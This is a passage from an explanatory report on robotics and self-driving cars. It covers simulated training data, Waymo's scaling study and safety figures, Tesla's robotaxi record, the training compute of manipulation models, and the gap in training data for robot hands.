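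MolmoBot, trained without real robot data, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere, such as a mug in a bowl. π0.5, a leading model from the company Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%. Part of this lead came from unfamiliar camera positions, which hurt π0.5 more. In a kitchen with the camera in its usual position for π0.5, MolmoBot scored 70% and π0.5 scored 63%. Another comparison isolated the effect of the data by training the network design of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, on the simulated data. This version scored 47%, while the original π0, trained on real data, scored 9%.

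The study gives less support to the idea that variety was decisive. For picking up objects, going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations clearly helped. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more environments made little difference, and adding more kinds of objects soon stopped helping on the real robot. The researchers suspect that varied shapes and movements matter more than varied rooms, partly because the model had already learned from internet images what many rooms look like. Each real-world test had only 30 attempts, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect.

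Simulating data for hands also takes far more compute than for legs. The Allen Institute's project used about 6,500 GPU-hours, and each chip produced about 53 minutes of usable robot data per hour. A person steering a real robot produces about 20 minutes per hour, after allowing for mistakes and resetting the scene. ANYmal's chip produced roughly 2,500 hours of walking per hour, nearly 3,000 times as much as each of the Allen Institute's chips. Those chips also had to set up scenes, plan grasps and draw camera images, and some of their work went into failed attempts. Each hour of data still cost only $2 to $5.

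The robot was less successful at opening doors. In nine real attempts, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults spoiled several attempts. All the tasks involved rigid, hinged or sliding objects, because simulators reproduce these well. The researchers say that cloth and tasks with complicated contact pose new difficulties, and that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work.

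*Zero-HLM* (2026) later extended the approach to humanoids that walk to a table and handle objects there. A model fine-tuned on 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well as one fine-tuned on 100 real ones. When the researchers moved the robot, the table or the objects, a model fine-tuned on 800 simulated demonstrations with more variety succeeded 69% of the time, against 23% for the model fine-tuned on 100 real ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but it shows why cheap simulated data is attractive even when each demonstration is no better than a real one. The Allen Institute's team doesn't expect simulation to replace real recordings altogether, and wants people to concentrate on recording tasks that planners can't perform or simulators can't reproduce.

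## Driving cars

Driving has by far the most real-world data of any embodied skill. Americans alone drive about three trillion miles a year, and developers can record how people use the steering wheel and pedals. Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any AI that acts in the physical world, including crash reports to regulators. That record gives some idea of what still limits a physical skill when data is plentiful.

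### Perceiving, predicting and planning

A self-driving car has to perceive its surroundings, predict what other road users will do, and plan its own path. Suppose the car is traveling at 10 meters per second, and a cyclist 30 meters ahead is riding at 5 meters per second toward a van parked another 30 meters on. The car and the cyclist will both reach the van in six seconds, and the cyclist will probably pull out to get around it, so the car should slow down or move over well before then. If the car slows, the cyclist may respond by pulling out sooner.

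For years, developers wrote a separate module for each part of the driving task. The perception module passed on a list of objects with their positions and speeds, the prediction module extrapolated their paths, and the planner scored possible routes with hand-written rules, such as a penalty for hard braking. Engineers could inspect and repair each module, but no module could use information that the previous one had left out. A planner that received only a box labeled "cyclist" could not take into account that the cyclist had glanced over their shoulder. Developers also had to keep adding rules for unusual situations.

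Neural networks gradually replaced the hand-written modules. Some systems now use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, while others combine only some of the modules. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published its most detailed evidence on scaling for a network that handles prediction and planning together but relies on a separate system for perception.

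### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The researchers selected half-minute segments and cut them into 541 million overlapping training examples. In each, the model receives five seconds of history and has to predict the next 11. Its input consists of the positions, speeds and sizes of nearby road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, without any images.

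The model predicts movement much as a language model predicts text. For each of eight road users, it picks a small movement for the next half second from a fixed set. It does this 22 times, each time based on what all eight have done so far. One of the eight can be the self-driving car, so the same calculation that predicts the others can also plan the car's path.

The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets spanning more than a hundredfold range. At each budget they compared small networks trained on many examples with larger ones trained on fewer, and found the size with the lowest error. The error L of these best models fell with training compute C along the curve

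L = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor. Including the floor made the curve fit much better, so returns were already diminishing. Real unpredictability may explain some of the floor, but Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of the scene, all of which developers could improve.

The table compares the best use of extra compute with the equal split that DeepMind's researchers recommended for language models in 2022.

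| | Language models | Waymo's driving models |
|---|---|---|
| Best network size grows as | C^0.5 | C^0.63 |
| Best amount of data grows as | C^0.5 | C^0.44 |
| Growth in network for 100 times the compute | 10× | 18× |
| Growth in data for 100 times the compute | 10× | 8× |

The exponents are uncertain by 0.08 for the network and 0.06 for the data, so the true split could be close to equal. The difference in size is much clearer, since the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model at the same compute. It therefore trained on far more data for its size. The driving network should grow somewhat faster than its data, but it starts so small that it would remain smaller than a language model over any realistic increase in compute.

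One possible reason is that most driving consists of going straight, so a model needs many examples to see enough of anything else. The researchers also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language does. Small networks suit cars, whose computers must respond within a fraction of a second. They also take little compute to train. The largest runs used around 10^20 FLOP, millions of times less than GPT-6 Astra, though Waymo's taxis may use larger models than those in the study.

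### Does better prediction mean better driving?

A model that predicts recorded driving well may still drive badly once its own errors build up. The researchers therefore briefly fine-tuned each model to follow a route and let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures, and the software picked one that agreed well with the rest and made good progress, then carried out its first tenth of a second. Other simulated road users could react to the car.

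A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the one for prediction error. Earlier studies had often found that models with better predictions did not drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs, whereas their own study changed only the scale.

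This is encouraging for robotics, but two of the three failure measures assess how closely the system resembles a human driver, which is not quite the same as safety. The range of compute was also too narrow to establish a law.

The team also varied inference compute by having models generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for each scene. Up to a point, a small model generating many futures could match a larger one generating few. Beyond that, the larger model performed better with the same compute.

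### A fleet that collects its own data

Once a taxi service is running, its cars record the roads all day. In an update published when its fleet had driven about 170 million miles, Waymo said the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covered the distance in the scaling study's dataset every ten days.

These miles are less useful for imitation learning than miles with a human at the wheel, because a model that copies the fleet's driving also copies its mistakes. Baniodeh and colleagues left them out. But the cars also record the human drivers around them. In a separate experiment, the team trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had the models predict the Waymo car's path. They estimated that ten miles of this observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Footage from other sources, such as roadside cameras, may be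 less useful than this estimate suggests, because all the observations came from Waymo cars, in the places where those cars drive.

The fleet probably helps most by finding rare events. A situation that comes up once in a million miles would appear about six times in the study's dataset, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about four times each week. Engineers can collect these cases, replay them in simulation with variations, and give them more weight in training. Baniodeh and colleagues review a 2024 study of about 30,000 hours of driving, in which Zheng and colleagues found that increasing the share of rare scenarios improved performance considerably.

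### Closed lanes and other rare events

As developers solve the common situations, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from uncommon ones. Waymo, for example, had trouble with freeway construction in 2026. The company stopped offering freeway rides in May. In June it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis for a software fix after at least 13 had driven into highway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

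Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways six days later, and the company paused freeway rides elsewhere (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars without a final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

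The dataset in the scaling study already included construction, road closures and freeways, so the problem was not simply a lack of recordings of construction zones. Road crews arrange cones, signs and trucks differently each time, and a car has to work out which lanes are closed while approaching at 100 kilometers an hour. More examples might solve this, but the fault could also lie in the perception system, the maps or the rules for when to stop.

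People still handle some situations that the software cannot. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars during 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one stop every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

### Sensors and maps in place of data

Extra sensors can reduce what a network has to learn. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 meters tall appears 30 pixels tall at a distance of 50 meters. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.7 meters, and the network must already have learned how tall such cars are. A lidar's laser pulse takes a third of a microsecond to reach the same car and return. The distance follows from that time and the speed of light, even if the object is of a kind missing from the network's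 training data, such as an overturned trailer. Radar measures speed directly and works in fog.

Detailed maps also help. If a map already contains every lane, stop line and traffic light, the car only has to find its position and detect what has changed. But the company has to map each city and keep the maps up to date, and a map is least useful where a road crew has just moved the lanes.

The investor news item *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain* lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's newest robotaxi, 42% fewer sensors than before. Waymo has evidently been able to remove some sensors as its software has improved.

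Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar or detailed maps, and trains its networks on video from customers' cars. The argument for this approach is that people drive with their eyes, cameras are cheap, and millions of privately owned cars encounter many more rare events than a taxi fleet does. A system that needs no detailed map could also expand to new cities faster.

### Evidence for Waymo and Tesla

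Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

Waymo did this analysis itself. It compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, so the result does not show that the cars are safe on freeways. The number of serious crashes is also small. Waymo reports a 94% reduction up to March 2026, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes in 221 million miles instead of an expected 50, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably. The figure for all injury crashes is based on many more crashes, roughly 185 instead of an expected 1,026.

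Tesla announced in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without anyone supervising from inside, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla chose the word "notable", and the distance is too short to prove much. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.4 in 380,000 miles, so an average driver would have about a one in four chance of driving that far without one.

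Tesla passed a million such miles by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its new two-seat Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, however, the four crashes in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 kilometers an hour, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

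The record of Tesla's driver assistance in customers' cars is longer but harder to interpret. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes with deployed airbags from January to September 2026, of which 414 were off the highway, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. Drivers were supposed to supervise these cars, so the crashes reflect human lapses as well as software errors.

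Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles in October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). That is a few hundred times Tesla's September total. Tesla has access to far more recorded driving, so a shortage of ordinary driving data probably didn't hold it back. The comparison can't show that cameras are insufficient, because Waymo also started earlier, uses detailed maps and expanded from small areas.

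### From early demonstrations to paid rides

In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004, the US military's research agency held a race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about 7 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year. In 2009, Google started the self-driving car project that later became Waymo, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. Waymo began charging for rides in the Phoenix area in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver, and opened rides without one to the public there in October 2020. For years before that, the industry had repeatedly promised such services too early.

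Growth then took a few more years. By early 2023, Waymo had completed its first million miles without a driver, and it reported two collisions serious enough for a police report over that distance (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports more than 400,000 weekly rides in February 2026 and operations in 15 US cities by October. Waymo is still expensive to run, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

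Hubbard reports that California alone had about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, up 50% in a year. Waymo's cars there had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting even minor contact. Collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although the cars drove 18% further.

### Why it took so long

Developers spent much of the time between the first demonstrations and a public service on the last few percent of driving situations. The 1995 minivan steered itself for 98% of the distance, which would leave a person steering for 2 miles in every 100. A driverless taxi has to go millions of miles between serious crashes. Reaching that level required better sensors, a shift from hand-written rules to trained networks, and large amounts of supervised driving.

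Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. On Waymo's benchmark, a human driver is in a serious-injury crash about once every 4.4 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer than that, a company needs to drive them about three times as far, or 13 million miles, without such a crash. Deaths happen about once every 80 million miles in the United States, so the same test for deaths takes about 240 million miles without one. Faster chips cannot shorten these tests much unless regulators and passengers accept simulated miles instead.

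Launching driverless cars in a new city now takes much less time. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a specialist behind the wheel in San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on October 14 that anyone in those cities could hail a ride. Waymo had mapped the cities and run supervised tests before going driverless, but most of the driving skill evidently carries over between cities.

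### What carries over to other robots

In the scaling study, simple imitation of recorded behavior kept improving with more data and compute, including when the model acted in simulation. This is somewhat encouraging for robot makers. Other robots may also benefit from small networks trained on a lot of data, because they too have to respond quickly.

Driving is physically very different from handling objects, though. A car must avoid touching anything but the road, and its software mainly controls steering and speed. An error of 5 centimeters rarely matters in a lane, but it makes a gripper miss a door handle.

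The supply of data differs even more. People drive anyway, so recording them adds little work, and watching another car from outside reveals nearly everything about its movement that a planner needs. Housework leaves no such record, and Baniodeh and colleagues consider it an important open question how to collect such data at scale for robot hands.

A fleet of robots could eventually supply the data, but only after the robots are useful enough for people to buy or rent them. Household robots may have an advantage over driverless taxis, because a laundry robot that drops one shirt in fifty could still be worth having. Its developers might therefore be able to start collecting data from customers at a level of reliability too low for a taxi.

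## Robot hands: the shortage of training data and the unused computing power

Manipulation, or handling objects with robot hands or grippers, probably has a greater shortage of training data than any other physical skill. Developers also train manipulation models with very little computing power, even when they own plenty of chips.

### How much compute manipulation models use

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the training compute of manipulation models with that of frontier models. Its researchers gathered robot models from two public lists, their own database, and suggestions from two robotics experts. They kept only models tested on a real manipulation task, and could estimate the compute for 26 of them. They fitted a trend to 14 of these, each among the five largest of its time.

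Most robot models start from a model already trained on text, images or video. Epoch AI counted all the compute used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions. The total for Google DeepMind's RT-2, for example, includes the vision-language model it started from and the image and text models inside that one. The count excludes compute used for simulations or for generating training data.

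The fitted line for the largest manipulation models rises from 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP at the start of 2018 to 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025, an 85,000-fold increase in 7.6 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The line for frontier models rose about 4.9-fold a year and reached 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest manipulation models used about 1% as much. Because the trend for robots is uncertain, the true share could be between roughly 0.3% and 5%.

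| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier trend at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 4% |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 130% |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 7% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.04% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, adapted for a robot arm | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.8% |

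PaLM-SayCan is an outlier because it used one of Google's largest language models, without further training, as one part of the system. If the language model's training compute counts toward the robot's total, any robot that takes instructions from GPT-6 Astra today would also count as a frontier model. Training on robot tasks takes far less compute. Epoch AI looked at this compute separately for ten models, and the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, or about 0.05% of the frontier trend.

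Epoch AI left out of its list any models whose compute it could not estimate even roughly. One of them is Google's Gemini Robotics, which builds on a Gemini model and may have been much closer to the frontier.

The comparison is also more than a year old, and robot developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The startup Generalist AI used more compute for its April 2026 model, GEN-1, than for the previous version, but gave no figure. A much larger increase may be coming. In September 2026, Figure agreed to buy $3.5 billion of computing from the cloud company Nscale, which plans to install up to 100,000 Nvidia chips, starting in the second half of 2027. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as was used to train GPT-6 Astra.

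### Why laboratories leave the chips unused

Epoch AI notes that many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger models of other kinds. These laboratories have the chips to train a robot model with 100 times as much compute, and would have a strong reason to do so if it produced a much better robot. Since they don't, Epoch AI infers that extra compute probably brings little benefit under current conditions, and that something else must be holding the robots back.

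The compute figures don't show what the limiting factors are. Epoch AI suggests they are scarce data and hardware constraints, and bases its conclusion about data on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary.

Two models in its dataset fit this explanation. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixtieth as much as Cosmos, yet it controlled robot arms better in Meta's tests. But Cosmos may have done poorly partly because it was slow to choose actions.

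The laboratories might have other reasons. Robots bring in little money so far, and a company that can sell access to a language model may prefer to use its chips for that. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, also expect robot makers to spend most of their capital on robots and factories. Figure is an exception. It committed $3.5 billion to computing power from Nscale, which Gonzales (2026), in *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push*, points out is nearly twice everything the company has ever raised. Figure made the commitment a week after announcing a huge project to collect video, which fits the idea that companies buy computing power once they have data to use it on. But Figure is only one company, and Nscale is also investing in it.

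The problem may instead be that the training methods are not ready, which is hard to tell apart from a shortage of data. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but robot models have had trouble learning precise movements from it. *EgoScale* (2026) and the startup Dyna Robotics have since pre-trained robot models on large collections of first-person video. To the extent that better algorithms make existing recordings useful, inadequate algorithms were limiting progress rather than a lack of data.

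### Small models for fast decisions

Robots may also use little training compute because they need small models that respond quickly. A language model can take a minute to answer without making the answer worse, but a robot that responds too slowly to a rolling cup may miss it.

A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose that a robot's cameras and instructions give it 500 tokens per decision, and that its computer manages 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's Jetson Thor, one of the best computers made for robots. The largest network it can run then has

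N = 10^14 / (2 × 500 × decisions per second)

parameters. This comes to 50 billion at two decisions a second, 10 billion at ten and only 1 billion at a hundred. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion.

Adding a bigger chip is difficult because it draws more power. According to Chiam and colleagues, a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, and a Jetson Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. One of Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so it would empty the battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot never moved. The Blackwell chip also needs liquid cooling.

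Many developers split the work of controlling a robot between two networks. A large one processes the scene and updates the plan a few times a second, while a small one turns the latest plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The large network can run in a data center because a short delay matters less for planning. Figure runs its whole Helix model on the robot, whereas Physical Intelligence runs π0.7, which has 5 billion parameters, on a separate data-center chip. Nvidia's DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and generates video of the predicted future before it acts. It needs two data-center chips to make about seven decisions a second, and would make fewer than one a second on a Jetson Thor.

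A model can also plan more movement at a time. Chiam and colleagues had one chip serve seven robots running DreamZero, with each response covering the next 1.6 seconds of motion. In 99% of cases the response arrived within 1.16 seconds, and the robots never had to wait. The team had simplified the model's calculations to make it faster but did not check how well it then performed its tasks. The robots would also react late to surprises, since a cup that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

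The limit on model size could explain much of Epoch AI's gap. Training a network of 5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, an enormous dataset, takes 6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 0.1% of the frontier trend. However, developers could train a large network and have a small one learn from its outputs, or run the large one in a data center, as Nvidia does. Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that a lack of chips didn't hold back the largest laboratories in 2025, but weaker evidence that a lack of data did.

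### What would happen if data became plentiful

A compute overhang is computing power that developers already have but cannot yet use effectively for some purpose. Once they can use it, they can scale up immediately instead of waiting for new chips. If training compute for manipulation models grew 4.5-fold a year, it would take about three years to increase a hundredfold. A laboratory with an overhang could make the same increase in its next training run, so progress might be unusually fast for a short time.

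How much the robots would improve depends on the scaling law. If the part of the error that scaling can remove falls as C^−0.1, where C is compute, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces it by 37%. If it falls as C^−0.05, the reduction is 21%. These percentages don't directly show how much less often a robot would drop a plate.

Using the spare computing power would also require a great deal of data. With 100 times the compute, network size and data could each grow tenfold, but ten times the parameters would make most robot models too slow to run on the robot. If the network stays the same size, using all that compute on new data would require 100 times as much data. Plentiful data would still not improve the robot's fingers, sense of touch or onboard computer. Most startups also lack spare compute. Figure, for example, describes itself as limited by both data and compute.

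### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation recordings reported at the time contained about one year of experience and took just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

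Goldberg takes the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says the 100,000 years cover text alone. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, and gets 20,000 years. On the same assumptions, 20 trillion tokens come to 15.4 trillion words, which would take 855 million hours, or about 98,000 years, to read without a break. Goldberg's figure is therefore reasonable for a model trained on that much text.

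An hour of reading may not be equivalent to an hour of robot experience. An hour of reading at this speed covers about 23,000 tokens, while a robot model that takes in three camera frames a second, at 100 tokens per frame, gets about 1.1 million. Measured in tokens, the 100,000 years become about 2,100. That figure is too low, because most frames look almost exactly like the one before.

Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than language models, because physical skills are more complex. But they might need less, because robot models can start from vision-language models that already recognize a towel, and only have to learn how to move it.

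The rate of data collection has changed most. The table converts several datasets into years of continuous experience, at 8,766 hours a year. ABC-130K is the largest openly available robot dataset, according to Understanding AI. Levin (2025) reports in *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* that the data company Scale AI had collected 100,000 hours by September 2025. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes the dataset used to train the company's first model.

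| Dataset | Type of data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Robots performing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| EgoScale | First-person video with hand movements | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Scale AI | Robots and human demonstrations | 100,000 | 11 |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | Mostly wearable devices | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Mostly wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| DYNA-2 (August 2026) | First-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

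Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours of experience a week in late 2025, or about 60 years' worth each year. If that rate doubled annually, the company would accumulate 100,000 years of experience in about eleven years. Figure's paid phone app now collects 35 minutes of video every second, or 2,100 years' worth per year. Most of this data lacks the robot motion commands that Goldberg's comparison requires, so the gap as he defined it has closed much less than these figures suggest.

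Generalist AI said in 2025 that data no longer limited robotics, yet it nearly doubled its dataset over the next five months. It also reported that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. Another hour of folding the same towel adds to the total in the table but probably teaches a model very little.

### Ways to collect data

Teleoperation records exactly what the robot saw and did, but it's slow. In the Robot Report interview, Goldberg says that eight hours of work give just eight more hours of data. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $18 billion in wages, not counting the robots. If mistakes and resetting the scene left only 20 usable minutes per hour, wages would exceed $50 billion. Operators also work slowly and less fluidly because they can't feel what the robot touches and often can't see it well.

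Varied training data takes more effort to collect. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that 50 people recorded robots on three continents for an open dataset called DROID, and that one of them spent a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. Xue (2025) writes in *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model* that recordings lose value whenever a company redesigns its robot.

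Other methods collect data without a robot. Generalist AI has people do tasks while wearing "data hands". *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes these as wearable pincers that record video and small movements. A person wearing them can work at nearly normal speed in a real kitchen and handles objects much as a two-fingered robot gripper would. The recordings don't show whether a robot's arm could reach the same places, so the model still needs some robot data later. Generalist AI reports using about an hour of robot data per task.

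Gloves and exoskeletons suit robot hands with several fingers. They can record finger positions and sometimes touch, and an exoskeleton also forces the wearer to move more like a robot.

Cameras worn on the head or body are the simplest to distribute. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free to film the work with cameras under its cleaners' cap brims. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploaded videos and more than 44,000 weekly users in over 100 countries. Figure has paid these users $15 million, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, which is less than a dollar per video. But software has to estimate the fingers' positions from the video, and Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass.

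| Method | Cost per hour | Realism for the robot | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Very high | Low unless staff move the robots |
| Handheld or wearable grippers | Low | Fairly high, but without the arm | High |
| Gloves and exoskeletons | Medium | Fairly high for hands with fingers | Fairly high |
| Head or body cameras | Very low | Low, no record of force | Very high |
| Robots at work | Low, because customers pay | Very high | Low at first |

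The best training data may be a mixture of human video and robot recordings. *EgoScale* used a large amount of human video, then a smaller set of matched human and robot recordings. Karl Pertsch, who helped organize two of the largest open robot datasets, told Davison that models will still need a lot of robot data to learn fine control.

### Robots that pay for their own data

Robots at work could supply realistic data cheaply, but they probably need to be trained on a lot of data before anyone will pay for them. Deepak Pathak of Skild AI described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem.

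Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get around the shortage of training data. Developers would combine learned models with hand-written methods for planning movements and controlling motors, choose a task that varies only a little, and have people help when the robot gets stuck. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, took this approach with machines that sort packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, which customers tolerate. Over four years, they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data, which the company has used for the related but very different task of stacking packages.

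The other way to start is to collect data from people, without using robots. Generalist AI, Figure and Dyna Robotics are all pursuing this approach. If it works, their first commercial robots could be general enough to collect varied data from the beginning.

Once robots sell in large numbers, the shortage of training hours could end quickly. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record about 6,700 years of experience annually, and 100,000 robots would pass Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 18 months. Collecting varied data would take longer. Factories already run thousands of robots around the clock, but companies save little of the data, partly because the machines repeat the same welds and coats of paint. A fleet that only sorted packages would also produce repetitive data, and nobody knows how many intermediate tasks it would take to progress from sorting packages to folding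 laundry.

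## Robot hands: what more training data has achieved

Since 2024, developers have increased the training data for manipulation models from thousands of hours to hundreds of thousands, mostly by recording people instead of robots. The extra data has helped robots a great deal in unfamiliar rooms and reduced the robot data they need for each new task. It has helped less with unfamiliar tasks, especially those with several steps.

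### How a model turns an instruction into a movement

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to output robot movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi presented in July. Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL processes the camera images and an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack". A smaller network combines the result with the current position of the robot's arms and produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. In the middle-sized version, Qwen3-VL has 4.4 billion parameters and the smaller network has 0.6 billion.

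The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps. During training, it receives recorded movements mixed with random noise and learns which way to change the numbers to get back to the recording. Suppose the right movement is 10 centimeters forward and the random starting value is 2 centimeters backward. The gap is 12 centimeters and each step closes a fifth of it, so the value goes from −2 to 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and 10. The real network estimates the direction again at each step and refines all the numbers in the chunk at once.

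Starting from noise helps because more than one movement often works. A gripper can pass a vase on the left or the right, but a network trained to give a single best guess may average the two paths and hit the vase. When the network starts from noise, different random numbers can lead to different complete movements. The method is also fast because the large vision-language model runs only once per chunk.

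Robots usually start on a new chunk before finishing the old one. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model predicts chunks of 50 small movements, which is one second of motion on most of its robots (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a newer prediction.

Xiaomi trained its model in two stages. Pre-training used more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, recorded without a robot. Software cut the recordings into segments of equal length, and another AI model labeled each one with a description of how the gripper and the objects moved. The labeling took about two weeks and used computing power in place of a great deal of human work. Post-training used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots, to teach the model to control robot arms and follow ordinary commands.

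### Early scaling studies

Before such large datasets existed, Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers on robot models for evidence of scaling laws. Only 13% had varied the data, network size or compute. For each experiment with at least three data points, they fitted a power law in which the failure rate falls toward a floor as one of these inputs grows. The exponents averaged 0.28 for data, 0.25 for network size and 0.14 for compute, though the compute figure comes from a single paper. With an exponent of 0.28, ten times as much data would prevent about 47% of the failures above the floor.

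More data helped much less with unfamiliar tasks. The exponent averaged 0.39 for familiar tasks and 0.16 for unfamiliar ones, so ten times the data would prevent about 59% of the avoidable failures on familiar tasks but only 30% on unfamiliar ones.

These numbers are rough. The typical experiment varied the amount of training data only tenfold, and many experiments had just two or three data points. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points, so a good fit to so few points means little. Most of the robots were also unreliable, with a median best success rate of 70%.

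### Success in unfamiliar rooms

The Xiaomi team had much more data to vary. Its scaling tests used only about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data because its compute budget was limited. Evidently, a company can be short of compute for experiments even if a lack of data limits its finished robots.

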